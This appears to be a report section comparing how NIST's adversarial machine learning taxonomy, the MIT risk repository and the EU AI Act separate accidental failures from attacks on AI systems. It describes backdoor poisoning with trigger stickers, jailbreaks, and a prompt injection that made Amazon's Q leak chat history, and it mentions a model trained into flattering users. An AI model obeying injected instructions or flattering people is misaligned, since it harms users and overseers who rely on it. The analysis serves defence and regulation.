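If 2% of such failures are attacks, a security investigation is worth starting whenever missing an attack would be more than 49 times as bad as a false alarm. That could easily be true for a system that helps to diagnose thousands of patients, but it would hardly ever be true for a misread holiday photograph.

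### How often people specify intent

The MIT AI Risk Repository gives some idea of how many risks can be sorted by intent. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected risks from existing classifications and coded them by intent. They call a risk intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is unexpected. "Other" covers risks that were described without a specified intent and risks that can arise either way. In the spring 2025 version, the database held 1,612 risks from 65 documents, and they could code 1,390 of those risks by cause.

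The same categories are in use for events that have happened. A language model has applied them to reports in the AI Incident Database.

| Intent | Risks in the literature | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | 34% (about 470) | 416 (42%) |
| Unintentional | 35% (about 490) | 560 (57%) |
| Other | 31% (about 430) | 12 (1%) |

The repository has grown since the shares by intent in the table were calculated. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced about 200 additional risks in December 2025, and the initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* now gives a total of more than 1,700 risks from 74 documents.

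Almost a third of the risks in the literature thus have no clear place under a rule based on intent. Slattery and colleagues coded risks as the original authors had presented them and did not guess at intent. One entry reads "Resilience against adversarial attacks and distribution shift", which puts both halves of robustness into a single risk. (They quote it as an example of unclear timing.)

Only 1% of incidents are classified as "other". News reports usually name a culprit or describe a malfunction, which should make intent easier to determine. But the automatic classifier may also choose a definite answer too readily, and its conflicting labels for Tay are a reason for caution.

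"Intentional" is also a much wider category than "attack on an AI system". People intentionally cause about 23% of the risks in the literature, and the AI itself is the intentional cause of about another 8%. The classifier labeled a human as the cause of only 281 incidents, so at least 135 of the 416 intentional incidents have some other cause. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 193 incidents, compared with 76 for the whole domain of privacy and security. Someone who clones a voice to commit fraud acts intentionally but does not attack the voice generator, so the crime falls outside Lin and colleagues' definition of security.

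Slattery and colleagues also sort risks by subject, which better indicates how the literature divides robustness. Security vulnerabilities and attacks make up 7% of the risks and appear in 37% of the documents. Lack of capability or robustness makes up 9% of the risks and appears in 56% of the documents.

### What intent predicts

Despite these problems, knowing that someone wanted a system to fail helps to predict what will happen next. Tay's users found a trick that worked, and others could copy it within hours. If Microsoft had removed only the "repeat after me" function, the people who were already getting Tay to agree with hateful statements could have continued. Lin and colleagues describe this as an "adversarial cycle", in which developers fix one weakness and attackers look for a way around the fix.

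Repetition alone does not distinguish attacks from accidents. As Khlaaf pointed out, software fails again whenever the same cause returns, and snow returns every winter. A better reason to record intent is that a vandal, unlike snow, can adapt to an improved classifier.

Trends in reported incidents are at least consistent with this. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident timeline*, the proportion of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the proportion due to lack of capability or robustness fell. Engineers may be removing accidental faults faster than they can discourage people from causing harm. However, the reports are voluntary, and about half of them now concern systems that generate images, voices or video, so cheap tools for fraud may explain most of the rise.

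Intent is therefore more useful for planning what to do after a repair than for choosing the repair. If snow caused the misread sign, the carmaker can retrain the classifier, test it on new pictures of snowy signs and have some confidence in the result. If a person caused it with a sticker, passing a test with that sticker isn't enough, and the carmaker should also pay someone to design new stickers.

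## The NIST taxonomy: sorting by what an attacker violates

Siva Kumar and colleagues first divide failures by whether someone caused them on purpose. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues cover only deliberate attacks. They sort these mainly by what the attacker violates: the availability of a system, its integrity, or the privacy of the information in it. For generative AI they add a fourth goal, misuse, which brings a concern of AI safety into a security document.

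The report, numbered AI 100-2, had several earlier versions, including a first draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), and one that NIST published in January 2024. The March 2025 edition has six authors, from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco and two government AI institutes, one American and one British. By their count, researchers had posted more than 11,000 papers on the subject since 2021. The guidance is voluntary, and its main practical use is to give engineers and standards writers a common set of names, with an identifier for each kind of attack.

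### Five questions about an attack

To classify an attack, an engineer first identifies the type of system. Predictive systems, such as sign classifiers, output a label or a number, while generative systems produce text, pictures or other content. The engineer then identifies the stage of the life cycle, since an attacker can interfere while developers train a model or after they deploy it.

The taxonomy's main categories are based on the attacker's goal. In an availability breakdown, the attacker stops other people from getting timely and reliable service. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system fail at its intended task and produce the output the attacker wants. In a privacy compromise, the attacker obtains restricted information, such as training records or the model's parameters. These categories correspond to the three properties of information security, but Vassilev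 and colleagues write "privacy" instead of "confidentiality" because researchers in this field use "privacy" for both stolen models and exposed personal data.

The engineer then lists what the attacker can control. The six possibilities for predictive systems are the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs it receives in use, the source code, the ability to send queries, and the "label limit". The last is a restriction: the attacker can add training examples but cannot choose their labels.

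Finally, the taxonomy sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack he knows everything, in a black-box attack he may know only the system's outputs, and gray-box attacks fall between the two. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical. Engineers study white-box attacks mainly as a worst-case evaluation, to find out how a system copes with the strongest possible adversary.

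### Two stickers on a stop sign

Vassilev and colleagues use the stickers from Eykholt and colleagues as an example of evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. The attacker has a copy of the classifier but needs no access to the training process.

A similar sticker could also be part of a poisoning attack. In 2017 Gu and colleagues introduced BadNets, the first backdoor poisoning attack. They added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The classifier learned to assign that class to any image containing the patch. For example, a dishonest supplier of photographs could add a yellow square to some of the stop signs in the training images and label them as speed limits. Once the classifier was in use, he could make it read a real stop sign as a speed limit by putting a yellow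 sticker on the sign.

| Question | Sticker designed to fool a finished classifier | Sticker that triggers a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Predictive | Predictive |
| Stage | Deployment | Training, then deployment |
| Goal | Integrity violation | Integrity violation |
| Control over | Inputs in use | Training data, labels and inputs in use |
| Knowledge | White-box | Black-box is enough |
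| Identifier | NISTAML.022, evasion | NISTAML.023, backdoor poisoning |

Changing one answer can change the identifier. If the first attacker has no copy of the classifier and can only send it pictures, his attack becomes black-box evasion, NISTAML.025. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, so this restriction is less of an obstacle than it sounds. If the second attacker cannot choose the labels, his attack becomes a clean-label backdoor, NISTAML.021, and he will usually need more poisoned pictures.

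The two stickers violate the same property, so a carmaker could not decide what to do about them from the goal alone. The stage and the attacker's capabilities are more helpful. Vassilev and colleagues recommend adversarial training against evasion, along with two methods that can prove resistance to small changes. They also describe ways to counter backdoors by cleaning the training data, reconstructing the trigger or inspecting the finished model.

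They report that, without further assumptions, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data, which makes it harder to separate attacks from accidents. Suppose a town marks its speed limit signs with a yellow inspection sticker, and many of the training photographs come from that town. The classifier could learn to associate yellow stickers with speed limits, much as it would from the dishonest supplier's pictures. An engineer with only the data and the model might not be able to tell whether anyone had planned it. Because no attacker was involved, the town's photographs would have no place in the taxonomy, although the remedy, better training data, might be the same.

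### What the goal predicts about testing

The attacker's goal is most useful for predicting whether an ordinary test will reveal the attack. Poisoning aimed at availability makes a model worse at everything. If an attack reduces a classifier's accuracy on 10,000 test photographs from 95% to 85%, the engineers will see 1,000 additional errors. Vassilev and colleagues note that standard performance measures usually expose such attacks, although developers would rather find them before training ends.

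A backdoor causes errors only when the trigger is present. If none of the 10,000 photographs shows a yellow square, accuracy can stay at 95% even if the attack works every time. An average-case test therefore detects availability poisoning reasonably well but is almost useless for detecting a backdoor, although both attackers tampered with the same training set.

The first digits of an identifier correspond to a goal, with .01 for availability and .02 for integrity, but they are a poor guide to the attacker's goal because many techniques serve several. Clean-label poisoning, numbered .012, appears under both availability and integrity. Prompt injection, NISTAML.018, appears under four of the five headings for generative AI. The fifth heading, supply chain attacks, describes a route of attack rather than a goal. A tester who reports only "NISTAML.018" has therefore not specified what the attacker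 achieved.

### Failures without an identifier

Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that flaws in design or implementation can cause failures "outside the context of adversarial use, such as inaccuracy", but their taxonomy leaves these out. A model's failure to recognize a stop sign covered in snow therefore has no identifier. The taxonomy also leaves out conventional attacks on the computers that run a model, so it doesn't cover copying a model's parameters from a badly protected server. It does cover working out the parameters from the model's answers, which it classifies as model extraction (NISTAML.031).

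Real attacks can closely resemble the accidents that the taxonomy excludes. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than calculating faint patterns, as Gilmer and colleagues would have predicted. Blur is also one of the corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich used to imitate ordinary camera faults. If a criminal blurs a bank's logo, the taxonomy classes the result as evasion. It has no identifier for the same error when a badly made web page has a blurred logo, although training on blurred logos might help with both.

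The report covers distribution shift only where it helps or hinders an attacker. For example, engineers often use recent data to retrain programs that detect attacks on industrial plants, because the plants' sensor readings drift over time. An attacker who knows this can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, until the program learns to accept them as normal and misses the real attack. The standard remedy for distribution shift thus creates an opportunity for poisoning. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Vassilev and colleagues also class as a case of poisoning, had the same weakness, as did Google's Gmail spam filter. Google continually updated the filter with new messages, and attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt it.

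Safety researchers want a model to recognise unfamiliar inputs so that it can act cautiously, and a security team could use the same ability to spot attacks. Vassilev and colleagues point out that adversarial examples may be out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data, but may also come from the same distribution, in which case a detector of unfamiliar inputs could miss them. Fang and colleagues proved that even unfamiliar inputs cannot be detected reliably in some cases where the familiar and unfamiliar data overlap. Tramèr showed that building a detector specifically for adversarial examples is no easier than building a classifier that resists them.

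The cleaning robot from "Concrete Problems" is harder to place. It may find adversarial examples while it searches for reward, but it is not an attacker in the taxonomy's sense, so AI 100-2 has no entry for the problem. An engineer who used the document as a checklist would still find a suitable tool, adversarial training.

NIST draws the line in different places in different work. According to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's study of incident management covers both attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", NIST's current term for what its earlier documents called "AI".) The wider scope suits incident responders because they often have to start work before they know whether there was an attack.

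### Misuse and "misaligned outputs"

The fourth goal, NISTAML.04, appears as "misuse violations" in the report's index and as "misuse enablement" in its text. An attacker with this goal deliberately gets around technical restrictions that a generative system's owner has placed on its use, such as those that stop it from producing content that could harm others. Jailbreaks are the best-known method, but someone who can modify the model may instead train it further until it stops refusing harmful requests.

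Misuse differs from the other three goals in who gets hurt. A privacy compromise harms a system's owner or the people whose data the system holds. When someone bypasses a safeguard to obtain instructions for a weapon, the victims may have no connection to the system. If hazards are sorted by the direction of harm, this is a safety problem. Vassilev and colleagues can treat it as an attack because they, like Qi and colleagues, focus on the safeguard.

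As a result, whether misuse counts as an attack depends on the developer's safeguards. A scammer who gets a fraudulent email from a chatbot commits a misuse violation only if the chatbot would normally refuse to write it. A developer could therefore eliminate misuse violations by removing every safeguard, even as harm to the public increased. A count of attacks under NISTAML.04 measures how well safeguards hold, so the harm a system does has to be measured separately.

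Vassilev and colleagues do not list the kinds of misuse that developers should prevent, because attackers use much the same techniques whatever the forbidden subject. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, define AI security and AI safety separately but put 19 attacker objectives and 25 categories of harmful content in one taxonomy. They argue that a single attack often involves both security and safety, for example when an attacker uses prompt injection to both get past a content filter and steal training data.

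A second safety term appears under integrity violations, where NISTAML.027 is called "misaligned outputs". In AI safety, misalignment usually results from a fault in a model's training. Vassilev and colleagues use the identifier more narrowly, for the effects of prompt injection through outside material. A model that reads an attacker's web page might give a false summary, hide a source or recommend a fraudulent product.

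Either meaning can apply without the other. A model that flatters its users because its training rewarded flattery is misaligned in the safety sense, but nobody has attacked it, so NISTAML.027 does not apply. A model with well-chosen goals could still obey a hidden instruction that it mistook for its user's. Someone who searched incident reports for "misaligned outputs" to learn about badly trained models would find hijacked ones instead.

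This entry is likely to become more important as models act on their users' behalf, since an attacker can then cause harmful actions as well as harmful text. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, which focuses on attacks on such agents and indexes them separately. The draft still classifies attacks by stage, goal, capability and knowledge. NIST is taking comments until 18 December.

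### Where the risk framework puts robustness

NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework covers more than attacks. It lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system, including "valid and reliable", "safe" and "secure and resilient". A safe system does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. Robustness, which falls under "valid and reliable", means that a system maintains its performance in a variety of circumstances, including some its designers did not expect. Adversarial examples fall under "secure and resilient", where they are listed as a common security concern alongside data poisoning and model theft.

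The stop sign example therefore involves all three characteristics. A classifier that fails in snow is not robust, and so not fully valid and reliable, while one that a sticker can fool has a security problem. If the car hits a pedestrian in either case, it is also unsafe. This arrangement avoids a difficulty with sorting by intent, because "safe" describes the outcome regardless of its cause.

Safety and security overlap somewhat in the framework. It defines a resilient system as one that can withstand unexpected changes in its environment, which would include the first snow of the winter. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. "Measure" has one item for safety and another for security and resilience, but the safety item also includes metrics for a system's reliability and robustness. An organisation that follows the framework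 will therefore probably test for snow at least twice, under safety and under resilience, and for stickers once, under security.

Vassilev and colleagues say they adopt the framework's concept of robustness, but they describe it more narrowly, as a system's ability to withstand attacks on its security and privacy. Adversarial training made Ford and colleagues' classifiers more robust in the AI 100-2 sense, but they did worse in fog, so they became less robust in the framework's sense, at least for fog. A supplier could advertise such a classifier as "robust" and cite NIST, while a buyer who knew only the framework would expect it to cope with bad weather.

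NIST is working on a new version of the framework, according to a notice on its *Executive Summary* (2023). In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of these changes would affect the separation of safety from security.

### The price of robustness

Vassilev and colleagues treat accuracy as average-case performance and adversarial robustness as worst-case performance, and report that improving one tends to reduce the other. Systems optimised to resist attacks may also be less fair to some groups.

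One of the recommended defences, randomised smoothing, makes it easy to see where the accuracy goes. The system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If the winning label has probability p in this noise, Cohen and colleagues proved that no alteration shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer. This is the formula of Ford and colleagues again, with p in place of 1 − μ, but for the smoothed classifier it is a guarantee instead of an estimate. With σ = 0.1 and p = 99%, the picture is safe from any alteration shorter than 0.23.

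Engineers can add more noise to get a larger guarantee, but noise also hides the details that distinguish one sign from another. If they triple σ to 0.3 and p falls to 80%, the guaranteed distance is only 0.25. Other pictures will now get the wrong label even without an attack.

To compare such choices, Vassilev and colleagues recommend Pareto optimality, an idea from the study of decisions with several objectives. One classifier is a Pareto improvement on another if it is better on at least one measure and worse on none. For classifiers f and g, with a for accuracy on ordinary pictures and r for accuracy under attack, this means

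$$a(f)\ge a(g),\qquad r(f)\ge r(g),\qquad \text{with at least one strict inequality.}$$

The Generalist++ method was a Pareto improvement on ordinary adversarial training because it raised both figures. An undefended classifier is more accurate on ordinary pictures, so compared with that, Generalist++ only offers a different balance. The Pareto front consists of the classifiers that can't be improved on one measure without getting worse on the other, and mathematics alone isn't enough to choose between them.

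A carmaker could choose by estimating costs. Suppose classifier A reads 90% of ordinary signs and 5% of attacked ones correctly, while classifier B reads 80% and 50%. If a share q of all signs carries an attack and every error costs the same, B is better only if

$$0.45\,q > 0.10\,(1-q)$$

This requires attacks on more than 18% of signs, which no road has. If an error on an attacked sign does 100 times as much harm as an error on any other sign, perhaps because attackers choose the most dangerous junctions, B is better once about one sign in 450 is attacked. The calculation still understates the attacker's influence, because he can increase q when he learns that the carmaker has chosen A.

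Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend a level of risk because, they say, it depends too much on the application. They do ask researchers to measure accuracy and robustness together and plot both, so that a new defence cannot look good simply because its designers reported only one of them.

It is unclear whether the trade-off is permanent. Vassilev and colleagues call it inherent, but they also describe accurate models that resist evasion as an open problem, which suggests they have not ruled out a solution. People read clean signs well and are not usually fooled by faint patterns, so the limit may come from current methods rather than the task.

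### Neither a subset nor a complete solution

Vassilev and colleagues conclude that adversarial machine learning is neither a complete solution to AI safety or AI security nor a subset of either. The scope of their taxonomy supports this. Perfect defences against every attack in the index would not protect a company with weak server passwords or help a self-driving car handle snow. Some of the field also falls outside safety, since a rival who copies a credit-scoring model by querying it may injure nobody. The misuse category is the main reason not to place the whole field under security, at least if security means protecting a system from its surroundings.

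The report's practical advice also draws on several fields. To protect training data, Vassilev and colleagues recommend two standard security measures, access controls and cryptographic hashes. They do not expect these to be enough, because designers cannot prove that common machine learning algorithms are secure, as cryptographers can for some of their algorithms, and because researchers have broken many proposed defences soon after publication. Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 in one study. More recently, NIST (2026) announced a proof, based on the logic of the mathematician Kurt Gödel, that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. But updating is risky when the new data come from people who might want to poison them, as the industrial detectors illustrate.

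Where a defence may fail, Vassilev and colleagues suggest that developers design the rest of the system on the assumption that the model will sometimes produce malicious output, for example by limiting the model's access to private data and to actions that are hard to reverse. Safety engineers do much the same for accidents. For example, a car that slows down at every junction on its map would be safer whether a sticker or snow had hidden the stop sign.

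## The EU AI Act: robustness and cybersecurity as separate duties

NIST's guidance on attacks is voluntary. The European Union chose binding rules, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, and its AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act places its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many used in recruitment, policing and medicine. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Broadly, its paragraph on robustness covers accidents, and the next paragraph, on cybersecurity, covers attacks.

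Both duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. A large company that breaches either duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 15 does not apply directly to the car at the stop sign, because vehicles have their own approval laws. In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, the European Parliament and Council expect those laws to incorporate matching requirements later. But Article 15 will apply to a program that looks for tumours in X-ray images if medical device law requires an outside body to assess the program, as it usually does for diagnostic software.

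### Errors in paragraph 4, attackers in paragraph 5

In the official wording on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise in the system or its environment. Providers may use backups or fail-safe plans. For example, a tumour detector could send a radiologist any scan it cannot read with confidence.

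Paragraph 4 also requires providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after sale. For example, if a hospital retrains the detector on its radiologists' reports, and the radiologists tend to accept whatever the detector finds, the detector will be trained to repeat its own mistakes.

Under paragraph 5, systems must be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. It names five problems:

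- data poisoning, or manipulation of the training data
- model poisoning, or manipulation of pre-trained components
- adversarial examples
- confidentiality attacks
- "model flaws"

Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control them.

The Act's recitals, which explain the law but are not binding, make the division clearer. Recital 75 describes *technical robustness* as resilience to problems caused by the limits of a system or its surroundings, including "unexpected situations". Recital 76, which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes in its guiding questions on compliance, describes cybersecurity as resilience against "malicious third parties". Attackers may also exploit the ordinary computers and networks around a model, according to the same recital as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.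 The cybersecurity duty is therefore wider than NIST's taxonomy of attacks, which leaves out such break-ins.

Recital 76 refers to malicious third parties, while Article 15(5) requires only that they be unauthorised. A researcher who alters a scan without permission to demonstrate a weakness is unauthorised but not malicious, so he fits the article better than the recital. A radiographer who alters a scan to help a friend commit fraud acts dishonestly, but the hospital has authorised her to handle scans, and she may not count as a third party.

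### A new scanner and an altered scan

Suppose the detector finds 94 of every 100 tumours in images from a hospital's old X-ray machine. The hospital buys a new machine whose images have a different contrast, and the detector then finds only 81. Later, a fraudster who wants to insure a sick man's life alters the man's scan on the hospital's network so that the detector misses the tumour.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, use a new X-ray machine as an example of distribution shift. They read paragraph 4 as covering unintended causes of failure and paragraph 5 as covering intended ones.

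| | New scanner | Altered scan |
|---|---|---|
| Technical cause | Distribution shift | Adversarial example |
| Duty | Paragraph 4, robustness | Paragraph 5, cybersecurity |
| Standard of resilience | "As resilient as possible" | "Resilient", with solutions appropriate to the risks |
| Useful evidence | Results on scans from many machines, and a way to notice unfamiliar images | Results of attacks under a stated threat model, and controls on who can change a scan |
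| Possible remedy | Collect new scans and retrain | Sign image files and make the classifier harder to fool |

The provider must prepare technical documentation before selling the detector. Annex IV of the Act requires this documentation to include the metrics used for accuracy and robustness, a description of the test data, and dated and signed test reports. For cybersecurity, the annex specifically requires the "measures put in place". A provider could read this as permission to list its defences without testing them against attacks, although the annex also requires metrics for the Act's other relevant requirements.

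*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) suggests checks for assessors, including stress tests with extreme loads and unusual cases, monitoring for changes in the data, and "chaos engineering", in which engineers deliberately cause faults to see whether the system recovers. The paper treats data drift, component failures and adversarial attacks together, as parts of "technical robustness and safety".

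One set of test images is unlikely to provide enough evidence for both duties. If the provider tests the detector on 200 tumours scanned by the new machine and it finds 81%, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so the drop from 94% is clearly real. But the same 200 images provide almost no evidence about whether the fraudster could fool the detector. To test that, the provider needs a threat model and a deliberate search for a change that fools it.

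Responsibility may also depend on the instructions for use. Article 13 requires them to state the expected levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels. If the provider listed the machines it had tested and the hospital connected a different one, the hospital may have breached its duty to follow the instructions. The hospital has a good defence if the provider never said which machines it had tested.

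### When nobody can find the cause

The detector misses 19 of 100 tumours scanned by the new machine. It would have missed six of the 100 on the old machine. If the new machine only adds errors, it causes 13 of the 19 misses, but it may be impossible to tell which 13. An attack could also be hidden among the misses, since a carefully designed pattern may look like ordinary noise.

Some precautions would help narrow down the cause of the errors. If the X-ray machine adds a digital signature to every file, the hospital can detect a change made on its network. But a valid signature does not rule out malicious software on the machine, or an attacker who poisoned the training data years earlier. The Act also requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, which the hospital could use to find out when the errors began and whether they coincided with the new machine's arrival.

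Article 15 has no rule for deciding which paragraph covers an unexplained failure. But the provider must satisfy both paragraphs before sale, so an authority can examine the evidence for each and find a breach even if it never learns why the detector missed a particular tumour. A provider with good evidence for both may have complied with Article 15 even though a patient suffered harm. If the detector still poses a risk, Article 20 requires the provider to investigate the causes and inform the authorities, whether or not it suspects an attack.

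The duty to report incidents also does not depend on their cause. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which the Act defines by their consequences. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (2024) points out that this links the duty to attacks implicitly, through the harm they may cause. For medical devices, the Act leaves injury reports mainly to medical device law, which also focuses on harm to patients rather than motive. A provider therefore cannot delay a report just because it doesn't know whether the scanner malfunctioned or was attacked.

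### Words that fit neither paragraph well

Nolte and colleagues identify several problems with the legal terms. Machine learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and attacks, but the Act puts resistance to attacks under cybersecurity. Legal writers also sometimes depart from the Act's usage. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes robustness under Article 15 as a system's ability to keep working when people deliberately try to subvert its safeguards, and deals with accidental failures separately.

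The AI Act's narrow idea of cybersecurity also conflicts with the EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act, whose definition of a cyber threat includes unintended harmful events. A flood that disabled the hospital's servers could be a cybersecurity matter under the 2019 law, but under the AI Act it would fit the robustness duty in Article 15(4) better than the cybersecurity duty in Article 15(5).

The term "model flaws" is also hard to interpret. The other four items in the list describe attacks or the inputs used in them, but a flaw can exist without an attacker, as the detector's poor performance on the new scanner shows. Since paragraph 5 concerns third parties who exploit vulnerabilities, the term probably means flaws an attacker could use. The two duties would still overlap considerably, because an attacker who knew about the scanner problem could imitate the new machine's contrast.

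Nolte and colleagues also point out that paragraph 4 says "as resilient as possible" while paragraph 5 says only "resilient". Taken literally, the Act seems to excuse providers for accidents they could not prevent, but not for attacks they could not prevent. That would be strange, since engineers have no general defence against adversarial examples. One could also argue the reverse, that "as possible" obliges providers to do everything technically feasible about accidents, while paragraph 5 requires only solutions appropriate to the risks. The Commission's plain-language summary avoids the problem by leaving out "as possible", but it has no legal force.

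*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues more generally that the Act and the standards in preparation do not specify robustness in enough detail. The provider could not learn from Article 15 whether finding 81% of tumours is good enough, or how many kinds of scanner to test. Some vagueness is unavoidable in an article that covers both recruitment software and medical devices, but it leaves the people who write the standards to decide much of what robustness requires.

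### Two working groups

Standards can give engineers' definitions legal weight. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the Act accurately, submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a system meeting the standard complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. Digital Policy Alert reports that a quality management standard reached this stage on 14 October 2026.

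CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have treated robustness and cybersecurity separately. Their draft cybersecurity standard, *Artificial intelligence* (prEN 18282, 2026), supports only paragraph 5. It includes measures for each of the five listed problems and separate testing requirements, including what testers should assume about an attacker's knowledge. According to the draft, providers cannot eliminate every risk. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another and justify the choice in its documentation.

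A different working group is responsible for robustness, and it is further behind. The German standards body DIN lists a September 2025 project that combined robustness with accuracy. According to its project page *AI trustworthiness framework*, work on a separate robustness standard began on 4 August 2026. CEN-CENELEC had already put the cybersecurity draft out for comment in May. The tumour detector's provider will therefore probably have an official method for testing altered scans before it has one for new scanners, although hospitals often replace scanners.

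The cybersecurity draft does not completely separate accidents from attacks. Its definition of cybersecurity, taken from recital 76, refers to "malicious third parties". But it defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. This definition does not require intent, so faint noise from an ageing X-ray machine could meet it.

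The draft also defines risk in two ways. The first definition, taken from the Act, combines the probability of harm with its severity. The second, for cybersecurity risk, concerns loss or disruption from an incident, and a note connects it with harm "to an organization". A missed tumour might do the hospital little harm but kill the patient, so a provider that used only the second definition could badly underrate the risk from the altered scan.

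Because the duties are separate, lawmakers can also let compliance with another law satisfy just one of them. Under the 2026 amendment, a high-risk system that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on products with digital elements, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Its provider must still demonstrate robustness. The tumour detector cannot qualify this way, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

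### Protecting the model itself

Article 55 of the AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. These models are advanced enough that they could cause harm across the EU, and the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the duty for general-purpose models is about protecting the model itself, for example from theft, while Article 15 is about whether a finished system can resist manipulation.

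As Nolte and colleagues note, Article 55 has no matching duty of robustness. Providers must carry out adversarial testing, but its purpose is to find and reduce systemic risks. If a company builds its tumour detector on a large general-purpose model that reads images from the new scanner badly, Article 15 requires the company to deal with the problem, while the model's developer has probably not breached Article 55. The company has some protection, since the Act requires the two to agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply.

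Recital 115 gives cybersecurity a broader meaning for these models than recital 76 does for high-risk systems. The broader meaning includes accidental leaks of a model, which need no attacker, as well as theft and the circumvention of safety measures. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models divides safety from security differently, placing resistance to jailbreaks under "safety mitigations" and protection against theft of a model's parameters under "security mitigations".

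### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but Article 15 does not apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, just before the first high-risk duties were due. Its official text sets new dates but leaves the wording of Article 15 unchanged.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
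|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council attributed the change to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. They also removed machinery from the group to which Article 15 applies directly, but medical devices remain in it. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws give equivalent protection, so that it can limit some of the Act's requirements. The tumour detector's duties could therefore become narrower before they take effect.

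A provider that lawfully sells at least one detector of a given type and model before 2 August 2028 may keep selling that model after that date without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The amendment does not settle whether retraining counts as a significant change in design. If it does, a provider that retrains its detector to work with the new scanner will have to comply with Article 15 at once, while a competitor that leaves the same fault unfixed can keep selling its detector without complying.

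## Language models: safety training under attack

A language model's failures are harder to count than a tumour detector's, because the model will attempt almost any task a user describes, including some its developer wants it to refuse. Developers therefore give the model safety training after it has learned to write. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on examples of good answers, including refusals of harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind people preferred.

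Qi and colleagues point out that someone determined to get a harmful answer will not give up after one refusal. To prevent misuse, a developer has to teach the model what to refuse and also stop people from getting round the refusals. Security researchers began studying ways of getting round them, which resembled the attacks on image classifiers they already knew.

Developers were slow to test for such attacks. According to Qi and colleagues, early red-teaming of language models, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers, seldom included the methods security researchers would consider. The 2023 report on Llama 2, which uses "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, was typical. Reports from OpenAI and Google also seldom examined systematically how attackers could defeat the safeguards.

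### Who attacks and who gets hurt

In a jailbreak, the user attacks the developer's safeguard. In prompt injection through outside material, the user is usually the victim.

| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection through outside material |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the attack | The user | An outsider, such as the sender of an email |
| What it overrides | The developer's safeguards | The instructions of the user or developer |
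| Who may suffer | Other people, the user, or nobody | The user, or the company that runs the system |
| What the user knows | Everything | Usually nothing |

Qi and colleagues give the example of Amazon's business assistant, Q. In 2024 a researcher showed that hidden instructions could make Q produce a malicious link. Clicking the link sent the user's chat history to the attacker's server. Prompt injection can also reduce availability, for instance by making a model work on pointless tasks instead of real ones.

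The two attacks call for different defences. A developer can warn users about suspicious links, but warnings don't help against jailbreaks, because the user is the attacker. The developer can close a jailbreaker's account, but the sender of a malicious email may not have one.

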